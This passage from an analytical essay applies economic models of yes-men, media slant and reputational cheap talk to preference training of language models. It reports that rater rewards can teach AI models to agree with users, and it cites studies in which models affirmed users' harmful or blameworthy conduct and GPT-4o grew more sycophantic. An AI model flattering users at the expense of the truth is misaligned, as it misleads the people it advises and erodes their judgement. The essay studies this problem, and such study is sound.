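| 16 | 24% | 2.56 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 56% | 7.25 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 83% | 26 | 3.47 |
| 0 (he knows her estimate) | 100% | nothing to recover | 4 |

In the bottom row the worker simply repeats the manager's opinion, and she learns nothing.

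### Effort against honesty

The hint also weakens the worker's incentive to do research. Without the hint, cutting the variance of his own error by one unit reduces the expected squared gap between his report and the manager's estimate by one unit. With the hint, a small cut in that variance reduces the expected squared gap by only (4/9)², or about 0.2, per unit. To get the same effort as before, the manager would have to make the worker's pay about five times as sensitive to the squared gap.

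Part of that effort might be misdirected. A small improvement in the hint reduces the gap by (5/9)², or about 0.31, per unit, so for the same effort the worker gains more by studying the manager than by studying the project. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on Prendergast's paper, describes this as the central waste, because the incentive scheme may richly reward work that is useless to a boss who wants a good estimate.

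Changing the size of the bonus does not remove the shading. In the example, any bonus for closeness, however small, makes 5/9 the best weight on the hint. Only a flat salary removes the worker's reason to shade, and it also removes his reason to work hard. Prendergast shows that firms may therefore do best to do without incentive contracts and accept less effort in return for honesty. Suppose the worker on a flat salary slacks until the variance of his error rises from 1 to 5. The manager would still learn more from his honest report than from the diligent but shaded one, from which she recovers a finding whose error has variance 7.25.

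In Prendergast's model, the incentive to conform causes losses even when workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average pay. In textbook models of incentive pay, by contrast, the usual drawback of a bonus is that it exposes workers to luck, and this drawback disappears if they are risk-neutral.

Shading is also likely to make firms more centralised. An honest report would reduce the variance of the manager's error by 3.2, whereas a shaded one reduces it by about 1.4. If a report costs her the equivalent of a reduction of 2, she would commission an honest one but will decide alone if she expects shading.

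Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the trade-off, showing that a firm can get both full effort and truthful reports with optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts. In the example, the manager might ask the worker for his finding and his hint separately, work out the 4/9 and 5/9 mixture herself, and pay him by how close the mixture comes to her estimate. He could not gain by lying about either number. But some pairs of false numbers would give the same mixture, so he would not lose by reporting them, and a practical contract would need something more. The conflict between effort and honesty therefore depends on the firm using a simple contract that rewards a single report.

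Overcoming Bias raises a different objection. In the model, a boss who revealed her estimate before the worker started could not reward effort, so she should hide it for as long as possible. But real bosses of yes-men tend to make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that they expect their own superiors to judge them by how well their subordinates agree with them. In both cases, the bosses want something other than a good estimate, which Prendergast's model does not cover.

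### When the rater has only a prior

The manager in Prendergast's model has her own estimate, but the same problem can arise when the rater has done no research and starts with only a prior belief.

Boot and colleagues study a vice president who has an idea for a project and asks an analyst to examine it. Everyone knows how likely she thinks it is that the project is good. Talented analysts always judge a project correctly, while untalented ones sometimes get it wrong. If an analyst recommends rejection, either the project is bad or the analyst is untalented, and the more confident she was in the project, the more she suspects the analyst. An analyst who cares about his reputation will therefore sometimes endorse a project that his own analysis shows to be bad. If she was pessimistic, he may recommend rejecting a good one. Boot and colleagues call this sunflower management, after the flower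 that turns toward the sun.

Boot and colleagues' model replaces effort with career concerns, since the analyst's wage depends on the vice president's opinion of his talent. A flat wage would make him honest, as it does for Prendergast's worker, but Boot and colleagues argue that the firm could not keep to it. An analyst whose reputation had risen above his pay would leave unless he got a raise, and the firm would want to dismiss one whose reputation had fallen below it. They also make the prediction about centralised decisions more specific. Senior managers should decide on projects themselves when they feel strongly for or against them, and delegate the rest.

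Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, apply this reasoning to news. Readers do not know how good an outlet is, and they rate it more highly when its reports match their expectations. Outlets that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports toward their readers' beliefs. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this can happen even when it makes everyone in the market worse off.

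Suppose that a reader gives a claim A a probability of 0.8 and its opposite, B, a probability of 0.2. Half of all sources are perfect and the other half are right 60% of the time, and all of them truthfully report what they find. A perfect source will report A with probability 0.8. A weaker source will report A with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If the reader sees a report of A, Bayes's rule gives the chance that its source is perfect as

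0.8 / (0.8 + 0.56) ≈ 59%

After a report of B, the chance is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.44) ≈ 31%

The reader has made no mistake. Most reports of B do come from weaker sources, and she would reach the same figures even if she were hoping for B.

Her reasoning becomes a problem when sources react to it. Suppose the perfect sources keep telling the truth, while the weaker ones know they are weak and care only about seeming perfect. A weaker source that finds B will be tempted to report A. As more of them do so, a report of A becomes less impressive and a report of B more so, until the weaker sources report A exactly as often as the perfect ones, 80% of the time. Neither report then affects a source's reputation, so the shift stops. By then, the weaker sources are reporting A in about 55% of the cases where they found B.

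Some of this is sound judgement. A source that is right only 60% of the time and finds B should still think A more likely (about 73%), because A was so probable to begin with. The case against slanting is clearer with better sources. If the weaker ones are right 90% of the time, their findings of B are usually correct (about 69%), yet the same reasoning leads them to suppress about 23% of those findings.

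### When the truth comes out later

Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less bias when readers receive independent evidence about the truth. The table shows why by giving the probability a reader assigns to a source being perfect, using the same prior and assuming truthful reports.

| What the reader sees | Weaker sources right 60% of the time | Weaker sources right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
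| A report of A, truth unknown | 59% | 52% |
| A report of B, truth unknown | 31% | 43% |
| A report that turns out right | 63% | 53% |
| A report that turns out wrong | 0% | 0% |

A weaker source that is right 90% of the time and has found B gains about 8 points of reputation by reporting A if the reader never learns the truth. If she always learns it, reporting B is better by about 20 points on average, because B is probably correct. Honesty becomes the better choice once she learns the truth about 30% of the time, so even partial feedback can remove the incentive to slant.

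Feedback doesn't help with weaker sources that are right 60% of the time. Such a source still thinks A is more likely after finding B, so A is also the safer report if the truth comes out. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show how general this problem is in *Reputational cheap talk*. Their expert wants to seem well informed, and his evaluator eventually sees both his report and the truth. In most of their analysis, the expert doesn't know his own ability.

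In their simplest case, with two possible states and two possible findings, an expert will report honestly only if the prior probability of the more likely state is at most the average accuracy of experts. In the example above, the average accuracy is 80%, the same as the reader's prior on A, so an expert who finds B thinks A and B equally likely and could report either. If the prior on A were 90%, he would still give A a probability of about 69% after finding B, and reporting A would be best for his reputation. Every expert would then report A whatever he had found, so the reports would convey nothing.

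This would matter little to a reader who only had to bet on A or B, since A would remain the better bet either way. But she would lose a warning, because an honest report of B would have raised her probability of B from 10% to about 31%, which might well justify a precaution.

If findings can take any value on a scale, full honesty fails under nearly all conditions. Suppose the evaluator expects a project to take 10 weeks (the prior mean μ, his best guess before any advice), with a variance of 1, and the expert's finding also has an error variance of 1. If the expert finds 12 weeks, his best guess of the truth is 11, halfway between the finding and μ. If the evaluator takes reports at face value and later compares them with the truth, the expert does best to pretend that he found 11. An evaluator who realized this would double each report's distance from 10, and the expert would then have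 reason to move his reports even closer to 10. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain the pull toward μ by the expert's fear that an extreme report will look like noise.

As in the Crawford–Sobel game, only coarse reports can be credible. In one equilibrium of this example, the expert reports only whether his finding is above or below the prior mean. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) find in *Professional Advice* that for experts of this kind, even the most informative equilibrium uses at most two messages, which convey the direction of the expert's information but not its strength. With the variances above, a report of "more than 10 weeks" or "less than 10 weeks" reduces the evaluator's error variance from 1 to about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for a fully honest report.

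Concern for reputation alone does not guarantee that an expert will conform. He has no reason to shade his report if the evaluator has no prior information, or if his finding is always either exactly right or pure noise. An expert who knows his own ability may even lean away from the prior. Able experts tend to reach more extreme conclusions, so if the evaluator expects to hear his final judgement instead of his raw finding, the expert has an incentive to exaggerate to look able.

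A strong prior does not always hurt communication. In *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, Vong (2025) finds that the receiver ignores the sender only when prior information is neither very noisy nor very informative, and that this holds however well informed the sender is. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's two-state case, by contrast, communication fails when the prior is extreme.

Laboratory evidence supports the main mechanism. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had people report on an uncertain state to evaluators who later compared the report with the truth. Reporters were more likely to be honest when the state was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, and also when evaluators expected honesty. The standard theory did not predict two other results, so it only partly fits the experiment.

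### When senders compete

Gentzkow and Shapiro find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. One reason is that a rival's report is evidence about the truth. In the example with weaker sources that are right 60% of the time, if another source has already reported B and the reader takes that report as honest, her probability of A falls from 80% to 50%. A source that now reports A looks no better to her than one that reports B. But if the other source has reported A, her probability of A rises to 94%. She then sees a 62% chance that a source is perfect if it reports A, and only about 12% if it reports B. Competition therefore helps when some rivals are willing to dissent, but when rivals agree, dissenting hurts a source's reputation more.

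Ottaviani and Sørensen model competition among several experts who care about how they compare with one another. They find that each expert has the same incentives as he would alone, provided that the errors in the experts' findings are independent and their payoffs take a standard form.

Competition for a prize can create yes-men. Cummins and Nyman (2013) study a rank-order tournament, in which pay depends on how employees rank against each other, not on how well each one does. Employees make investment decisions using information they gather privately, and the contest can push those decisions too far toward what people already believed. The threat of such behaviour can lead the firm to abandon the contest's incentives or to make them stronger than would otherwise be efficient, and employees' effort to gather information falls or rises with the incentives. *Information Management in Rank-Order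 Tournaments*, a related paper by Nyman and Cummins, finds that yes-men appear when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards.

Cummins and Nyman find that the problem eases when the employees' sources of uncertainty are more strongly correlated, or when each employee is paid under an individual contract instead of competing in a tournament.

### The labeller in the manager's place

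These models fit preference training because a labeller often can't observe the quality of the two replies she compares, and her choice determines the reward. The table sets out the parallels and the evidence for each.

| In the models | In preference training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The manager who cannot observe the truth | A paid labeller, or a user who rates replies | Some: crowd-workers chose corrections less often as misconceptions got harder |
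| Her own estimate or prior | What the rater believes before reading the replies | Inference: the regression by Sharma and colleagues used closeness to the user's views |
| The hint | The view in the prompt, or beliefs that raters commonly hold | Models do respond to stated views; that these serve as hints about the rater is inference |
| Pay for closeness | The reward model's score | Raters' choices set the score; that they use their own opinion as a yardstick is inference |
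| Later sight of the truth | A test or answer key, or the user's later experience | Inference from the economic models |
| The tournament | The choice between two replies | Inference from the economic models |

The most important gap is in the second row. Prendergast's worker conforms to the person who sets his pay. In preference training that person is the rater, who may not be the user whose view the reply affirms. For example, a labeller who knows the arithmetic would mark down a reply that agreed with the saver about her fund. Training on that labeller's choices would teach the model to agree with the labeller, and so to correct the saver.

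The yes-man account therefore predicts sycophancy toward users only under further conditions. The rater might be the user, as with thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT. A paid labeller might share the user's mistake, or a labeller with no firm view might treat the user's confidence as evidence. To find out which of these matters, researchers could record raters' beliefs before showing them any replies, then test whether their choices follow those beliefs or the user's. If raters who know that the user is wrong still prefer agreement, the yes-man account cannot explain their choices.

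When the rater is the user and has typed her opinion into the prompt, the assistant knows exactly what that opinion is. In Prendergast's model, a worker with such exact knowledge only repeats the manager's view. Actual assistants are less sycophantic than this, and one likely reason is that users also reward things other than agreement, such as an explanation they can follow or a sum they can check. In Sharma's tests, corrections did better when they came with explanations, whereas the manager in Prendergast's model sees only a number, without reasons.

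A careful rater could still teach a model to agree. Suppose a user has stated a view on each of 100 questions and is right on 80 of them, but cannot check any. For each question she compares two equally well-argued replies, one that agrees with her and one that does not. The replies give her no net evidence either way, so her best policy is always to choose the one that matches her view. She will be right 80 times, the best she can do, but her other 20 choices will reward agreement with a false view. On those 20 questions the average log-odds over mixed pairs would favour agreement, even if she took no pleasure in being agreed with.

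The same 100 choices also reward 80 true replies. This corresponds to Prendergast's conflict between effort and honesty, because the ratings that train a model to agree are also among those that train it to be accurate. A developer who stopped using the ratings would be like a firm that gives up incentive pay. The model would no longer be rewarded for conforming, but it would also lose whatever it could have learned from the raters. This comparison is an inference, and it doesn't show which effect would be larger for a given model.

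Better-informed raters should reduce the problem. In the manager and worker example, if the manager's error variance were 1 instead of 4, the worker would put a weight of 1/3 on the hint instead of 5/9, and the error variance of the finding the manager recovers would fall from 7.25 to 2. A labeller can check the saver's arithmetic in a minute, but checking a medical claim takes expertise, and she cannot check a forecast at all on the day she rates it. The theory therefore predicts that training will reward agreement least for the arithmetic and most for the forecast. The crowd-workers did worse on harder misconceptions, which is consistent with this, but any account in which people sometimes miss errors would predict the same.

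In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a reader can change her opinion of an outlet when the truth emerges. But a labeller usually rates replies as soon as she has read them, so if the truth emerges later, it doesn't affect the reward unless the developer collects a new rating.

The tournament comparison is the loosest. A choice between two replies resembles a rank-order contest, and when both replies come from the same model, their errors are probably correlated, which in Cummins and Nyman's analysis would make yes-man behaviour milder. Their other finding would be a reason to rate each reply separately. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings already do that, and OpenAI believes that adding a reward based on them helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025.

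## When the receiver likes to be agreed with

The manager in Prendergast's model rewards agreement only because she cannot see the truth. Other receivers may enjoy hearing that they are right, or may trust welcome news more than the evidence warrants. A sender who depends on such a receiver has a reason to agree with her even when agreement is no indication of the advice's quality.

### Readers who pay for confirmation

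*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) studies newspapers whose readers like stories that fit their beliefs. These newspapers can give opposite impressions of the same event without printing anything false, by choosing which details to include. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper might warn of a recession, give only the new level and quote a gloomy economist. Another might announce a turnaround, mention only the small increase and quote an optimistic strategist.

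In the model, a newspaper receives data d about the state and publishes a report n. If the reader's belief is μ, her enjoyment of the paper is

u − χ(n − d)² − φ(n − μ)² − P

Here u is the basic value of reading a paper and P is its price. The number χ measures how much she dislikes slant, and φ measures how much she dislikes news that contradicts her. A monopoly can charge her whatever the paper is worth to her, so it chooses n to make the two penalties together as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

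n = (1 − w)d + wμ, where w = φ / (φ + χ)

The report therefore falls between the data and the reader's belief, and w is the fraction of the distance it moves from the data toward that belief. In the earlier example, two savers each have £75 left of £100, but one believes she has £100 and the other believes she has £50. If they dislike slant and contradiction equally, w is 1/2, and their newspapers would give them the impression that they have £87.50 and £62.50 respectively. If they dislike slant three times as much as contradiction, w falls to 1/4 and the figures become £81.25 and £68.75.

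When readers want only information (φ = 0), newspapers report the data without slant, whether there is one newspaper or two. If all readers share a belief and like seeing it confirmed, two competing newspapers both slant toward it, and competition only lowers the price. If readers disagree, the newspapers divide the market and slant toward extreme positions, although someone who read both could get an unbiased picture. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does. Gentzkow and Shapiro, who model readers as caring only about quality, are more hopeful about competition.

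In this model, a newspaper has a reason to slant its news even if nobody doubts its quality. Readers know from experience how the paper slants its news, and they buy it partly for that reason. But they never have to act on what they read. A saver who likes reading that she has £87.50 may later spend money she doesn't have, yet the only harm from slant in the model is her general dislike of it.

### Conformity for the sake of esteem

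*A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) attributes the pressure to agree to a concern for esteem. *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) summarises Bernheim as arguing that people conform because departing from a social norm damages their status. People with different private views will act alike if they care enough about status.

A simplified example, which is not Bernheim's, shows how this works. Suppose private views range from 0 to 10 and the norm is 5. A person loses the square of the distance between her stated view and her real one, plus 4 in esteem if she visibly departs from the norm. Someone whose real view is 6.5 loses 2.25 by saying 5 and 4 by saying 6.5, so she says 5. Everyone with a view between 3 and 7 does the same, while people with more extreme views state them truthfully. A listener who hears "5" learns only that the speaker's view is between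 3 and 7.

Moderate dissent therefore disappears from public view even though nobody has offered to pay for agreement. But like Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, this theory leaves out the central problem of advice. Bernheim's people express their own preferences. They have no information that somebody else needs, and no receiver's decision depends on their honesty.

### A reward for seeming truthful

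In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2023) studies a game that does include such a fact. The state has two possible values. The sender learns the state and sends one of two messages, and the receiver then rates the probability that the message is true. The sender gets a benefit τ from telling the truth, plus γ times the rating, so γ sets the reward for being believed.

If the receiver reasons correctly, honesty is an equilibrium however large γ is. In this equilibrium, he believes every message, and an honest sender gets the full τ + γ. The game may have other equilibria, but the reward alone gives the sender no reason to abandon this one.

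Thaler then assumes motivated reasoning, which means that the receiver's preferences distort his judgement of the evidence. The receiver adds λ/2 to his rating of a message he would like to be true and subtracts λ/2 from his rating of an unwelcome one, as far as the limits of 0 and 1 allow. Suppose that he expects honesty and the truth is unwelcome. An honest sender gets τ + γ(1 − λ/2), whereas a liar gets γ. The sender will therefore tell the truth only if

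τ ≥ γλ/2

Suppose honesty is worth 10 points to the sender and λ is 0.3. With γ = 50, the sender loses 7.5 points in ratings by telling an unwelcome truth, so honesty is still the better choice. With γ = 100, the loss is 15 points and the sender lies. A larger reward for seeming truthful can therefore make people less truthful, because it increases the loss from every unwelcome truth without increasing the sender's own benefit from honesty.

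The receiver may also fail to anticipate the change. If he thinks his own λ is only 0.1, and assumes the sender thinks so too, he will expect honesty until γ reaches 200. At γ = 100, he would still trust a sender who has already started to lie.

Thaler tested these predictions in September 2021 with 750 American social media users, half leaning Democratic and half leaning Republican. One question was whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher or lower rate of violent felonies than US citizens. Receivers first stated how likely they thought each answer was. Senders learned the correct answer, and sometimes the receiver's party, then chose a true or false message for each belief the receiver might have stated. Receivers then rated how likely each message was to be true, and earned more for accurate ratings.

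Higher ratings gave one group of senders a better chance of a cash bonus, while another group gained nothing from the ratings. Receivers knew which kind of sender they had.

The payment raised the share of false messages by 7.3 percentage points, an increase of 34%. The table compares the two groups.

| | Senders without the incentive | Senders paid for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extra false messages when the falsehood, not the truth, suited the receiver's party | 0.5 points | 7.1 points |
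| Extra false messages if the receiver was sure of the wrong answer instead of the right one | 6.3 points | 24.8 points |
| Senders who never sent a false message | 43% | 21% |

Neither of the first two effects is statistically distinguishable from zero for senders without the incentive. Senders with the incentive responded strongly to what the receiver already believed, which fits the yes-man account. But even when the receiver's stated belief was the same, they lied more to please his party, by 7.1 points. This suggests that they expected him to favour his own side more than his prior would justify.

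Receivers didn't notice the effect of the payment. They rated paid senders 0.3 points higher on average than the others, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In the cases with the largest effect, paid senders were 10.7 points less truthful, but ratings fell by only 1.1 points. Inattention does not explain this well, since receivers had practised the sender's role and took the sender's own party into account.

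Senders overestimated how partisan receivers were. They predicted that receivers with no prior leaning would rate welcome news 30 points higher than unwelcome news. The actual gap among receivers with paid senders was about 11 points, and part of that came from the receivers' prior beliefs, so a sender can pander to a bias that receivers mostly don't have.

A third group of senders earned more if the receiver judged them more truthful overall than a rival. This incentive had no significant effect on how often they told the truth. The estimates are noisy, but Thaler takes them to suggest that senders respond more to rewards for making each message seem true than to rewards for seeming truthful overall. Thumbs-up ratings of ChatGPT's replies resemble the more harmful per-message scheme, because users rate one reply at a time.

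The first experiment does not show whether senders were responding to motivated reasoning or to some subtler expectation about how receivers interpret messages from people. Thaler ran another experiment in which a computer produced the messages. Receivers gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. The computer then showed them two messages, one placing the answer above the guess and one placing it below, and receivers judged which was true. They judged the message that suited their party more likely to be true 38% of the time and less likely 29% of the time, although they had no rational grounds for favoring either message.

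Senders knew the answer and had to pick one of the two messages. Those who earned more when the receiver believed their message picked the false one 14.5 percentage points more often when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did. On political questions, most senders also gave up some potential earnings to learn the receiver's party. Among senders paid to be believed, those who happened to learn the party picked the false message 6.5 percentage points more often than those who did not.

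### Agreement that has nothing to do with the work

Thaler's receivers were at least trying to judge whether a message was true. Robin and colleagues tested whether people also reward agreement on matters unrelated to the job. The 500 students they recruited in Lyon began by rating a painting, a piece of reggae music and two policy proposals: a carbon tax and legal status for illegal immigrants.

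The researchers then formed groups of one manager and three workers. Each worker answered two trivia questions, and the manager gave one worker 10 points and the other two 5 points each. She earned 12 points whatever she decided. Before deciding, she could look at the workers' scores and at their opinions on one of the four topics. A worker's taste in painting is poor evidence of his general knowledge, so a manager who cared only about performance had little reason to consider it.

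In the basic version, workers could not change their opinions. Having the best score raised a worker's chance of the higher payment by about 32 percentage points, and having the opinion closest to the manager's raised it by 22. In another version, workers learned the manager's opinion and could revise their own before she saw it. They moved closer to her in 57% of the cases where they had disagreed. When a lottery decided the payments, making flattery useless, they still did so in 32% of cases. Most of the conformity was strategic, but some workers apparently moved toward the manager's view for its own sake, as Bernheim's theory predicts.

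Managers were less naive than Thaler's receivers. When they knew that workers could revise their opinions, the advantage of having the closest opinion fell from 22 points to 10. Of the 71 managers Robin and colleagues could classify, 20 rewarded only good scores, 22 rewarded both scores and agreement, and 10 rewarded only agreement. Most of the others showed no clear pattern. A reward model trained on the pooled choices of people like these could learn to favour agreement even though many of them did not.

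Workers also conformed less when they had to pay one point to revise their opinions. The share of cases in which they kept their original view rose from 37% to 64%. Preference training has no obvious counterpart to this fee, or to the workers' reluctance to abandon strongly held opinions.

### What affirmation does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how language models respond when people describe their own conduct. They compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human judgements. Newer models have since replaced some of these. The researchers used another language model to classify the replies, then measured the share of each model's clear verdicts that affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

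On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For general requests for advice, the figure was 48%, and the human rate was 39%. The 48% may be a difference in percentage points, because the article's chart labels each model with its difference from that human rate. The models' rate would then be about 87%. If the 48% is a relative increase, their rate would be about 58%.

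The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. They chose only posts where the community had blamed the writer, so the human rate of affirmation was zero. The models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases. They also affirmed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum, without knowing the community's verdict. They read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the verdict against them. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm or neutral, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 participants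 each discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour.

The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

| Participant's judgement | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
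| I would try to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, affirmation raised participants' conviction that they were right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. It also raised their wish to return to the AI by 13%. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to conviction or willingness to repair. Participants trusted replies less if they thought an AI had written them, but the affirmation influenced them just as much.

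Cheng and colleagues gave every participant either affirmation or disapproval, with no neutral condition, so their experiments cannot show how much of each difference came from the affirmation and how much from the disapproval. They report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who was at fault, so some of the affirmation there may have been deserved. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of sycophancy in the strict sense, though participants were only saying what they would do in somebody else's situation.

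Because users rate affirming replies more highly, Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct the problem. But users may not always want more agreement, since the economists Conlon and Schwardmann found that users did not prefer more sycophancy.

Participants may have given higher ratings because they liked being affirmed, or because they took agreement as a sign of competence, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers do with newspapers. They often described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair", and affirmation raised their trust in the model's competence. These results are consistent with either explanation, or both.

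### Separating pleasure from inference

We cannot tell from an adviser's reports alone which motive produced them. The worker in the earlier example put a weight of 5/9 on his hint of the manager's opinion, and a newspaper would slant its reports by the same amount if φ were 5 and χ were 4.

The two cases differ in how they respond to better evidence. If the manager learned the true length of the project before she paid the worker, the worker's best weight on the hint would fall from 5/9 to 1/5. The remaining 1/5 would be sound judgement, because a hint about the opinion of somebody who knows the truth is evidence about the project. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, by contrast, the pull is φ/(φ + χ), which does not depend on how much the reader knows. Evidence of accuracy should therefore weaken agreement that comes from an inference about quality, but have little effect on agreement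 that comes from a taste for confirmation.

Robin and colleagues' experiment is a partial test. In one version, they gave all three workers the same four trivia questions, which made their scores a better guide to ability. In another, they tied the manager's own pay to the workers' scores. Both changes led managers to give more weight to performance, but managers still rewarded agreement, giving the worker with the closest opinion an advantage of 16 to 17 points.

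Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, separate the two motives more directly. They note that the motives usually can't be distinguished from data on what people choose to read, because a reader who likes confirmation and one who takes it as a sign of quality will choose the same newspaper. They therefore changed what people believed about a single outlet, the *Boston Herald*.

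A report by the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a higher minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Herald* published one article that mentioned only the lost jobs and another that gave both figures. Chopra and colleagues showed each participant the report's findings and told them about one of the articles, then offered a newsletter with the newspaper's top stories on economic policy. A second experiment used the newspaper's coverage of a Republican healthcare plan, where the one-sided article favoured the Democrats.

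Both Biden and Trump voters considered the newsletter less accurate after learning of one-sided coverage, whichever party it favoured. If they had cared only about accuracy, both groups should have become less willing to subscribe. The table shows the percentage-point difference in sign-up rates between voters who learned of one-sided coverage and those who learned of the balanced article.

| | Coverage slanted to the right | Coverage slanted to the left |
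|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | +0.5 | −5.2 |
| Biden voters | −8.6 | −2.6 |

Only the two drops in response to hostile slant are statistically distinguishable from zero. They are large relative to the 18–19% of the corresponding comparison groups who signed up. Slant toward the reader's own side did not clearly reduce demand, so people seem to have accepted some loss of accuracy in return for confirmation. But it did not clearly increase demand either, which suggests that the loss of accuracy still made the newsletter less appealing. Chopra and colleagues use a simple model of the choice to estimate that accuracy and confirmation are similarly important to readers.

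Asking people what they value would be a poor substitute for such an experiment, because someone who enjoys agreement may sincerely experience it as accuracy. In Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006), Mullainathan says that "accuracy as judged by the consumer" is what matters commercially, and that viewers of CBS and Fox each consider their own channel accurate and the other biased. A useful test therefore needs evidence that the receiver cannot easily reinterpret, such as an answer key.

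Researchers studying language models could give raters such a key and compare those who had stated a false view themselves with those judging a stranger's conversation. If raters preferred the reply that endorsed the mistake 20% of the time when the mistake was their own and 5% when it was a stranger's, doubt about the facts could not easily explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues' participants had no such key, so we cannot tell from their ratings how much of the preference for affirmation would remain if they had one.

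## A constant bias compared with a bias toward the receiver's belief

The two savers from the earlier example both have 0.75 of their money left, but one believes she has 1 and the other 0.5. A broker with a constant bias of 0.1 wants both to act on 0.85. Suppose an assistant wants each saver to act on a value 40% of the way from the truth to her own belief. It also wants the first saver to act on 0.85, but it wants the second to act on 0.65. Anyone who saw only the first saver's conversation could not tell the assistant from the broker.

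The Crawford–Sobel game can model the assistant's preference as easily as the broker's, but replacing the broker's preference with the assistant's changes how much the sender can convey and which messages are precise.

### The pull as a bias

Let μ again be the receiver's prior mean, and let w be the pull, the weight from 0 to 1 that the sender puts on it. The sender wants the action

(1 − w)ω + wμ

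The receiver still wants ω, so the sender's bias is the difference between the two:

(1 − w)ω + wμ − ω = w(μ − ω)

A bias toward the receiver's belief is zero when the truth matches that belief. It is upward when the truth is lower than she thinks and downward when the truth is higher. It also grows in proportion to her error, so the sender has the strongest incentive to mislead her when she is most wrong.

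A sender can have this preference without wanting to please the receiver. Kawamura (2015), in *Confidence and competence in communication*, studies a sender who trusts his own information less than the receiver does. Suppose the receiver thinks he always observes the true state, while he thinks he has observed pure noise with probability w. He then wants her to put weight 1 − w on his finding and w on the prior mean, which is the same action the sycophant prefers. The two senders have the same equilibria, so an observer cannot tell from messages alone whether an adviser is sycophantic or underrates itself. Kawamura also notes that this sender resembles Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts.

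For a given belief, the sycophant's bias varies only with the state, and economists have studied such biases in general. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, calls a bias inward if the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does in the lowest state and a lower action in the highest state. An outward bias is the reverse. A sycophant has an inward bias, and a contrarian who wanted to push people away from their beliefs would have an outward one.

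### Solving the game

Suppose, as before, that every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely, that losses are squared, and that both parties know the sender's bias. The prior mean is then 1/2. As with a constant bias, the sender reveals only an interval, and his preferred action at a boundary y is halfway between the midpoints of the intervals on either side of it. With x and z as the neighbouring boundaries, this gives

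(1 − w)y + w/2 = (x + 2y + z)/4

The equation becomes simpler if we measure boundaries from the receiver's belief. Let xᵢ be the distance of boundary i from 1/2, negative for boundaries below it. Then

xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁ = (2 − 4w)xᵢ

This is Kawamura's equation for an underconfident sender with no other bias, and the results below follow from it. With w = 0, each boundary is the average of its neighbours, so the intervals are all equally long and there can be any number of them. With a positive w, the boundaries are spaced like points on a sine wave. Let θ be the angle, in radians, for which cos θ = 1 − 2w. An equilibrium with N intervals has the boundaries

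xᵢ = sin((i − N/2)θ) / (2 sin(Nθ/2)), for i from 0 to N

The equation holds because sin(α + θ) + sin(α − θ) = 2 cos θ sin α, and the denominator puts the two ends at −1/2 and 1/2. The outermost intervals have a length proportional to cos((N − 1)θ/2), which is positive only if

(N − 1)θ < π

The largest possible number of intervals is therefore π/θ, rounded up if it is not a whole number.

### A pull of 0.1

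If w = 0.1, then cos θ = 0.8, θ is about 0.644 and π/θ is about 4.88, so the sender can distinguish at most five intervals. Their lengths are about 0.089, 0.253, 0.316, 0.253 and 0.089.

The sender is vaguest near the receiver's belief, where the two almost agree, and most precise at the extremes, where they disagree most. As in the broker's case, the intervals must widen in the direction of the bias, which here is toward the belief. A message that the receiver is badly wrong is therefore fairly exact, but a message that she is about right could come from any state in nearly a third of the scale.

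For a fair comparison, the constant bias should have the same mean square as w(1/2 − ω), which is w²/12 over all states. This gives a constant bias of w/√12, or about 0.029. A constant bias of this size allows four intervals, with lengths of about 0.077, 0.192, 0.308 and 0.423, which widen in one direction only. The receiver's mean loss is 0.0094, compared with 0.0055 when the sender is pulled toward her belief.

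The table makes the same comparison for other values of w. The losses are those in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

| Pull w | Most intervals | Receiver's mean loss | Matching constant bias | Most intervals | Receiver's mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
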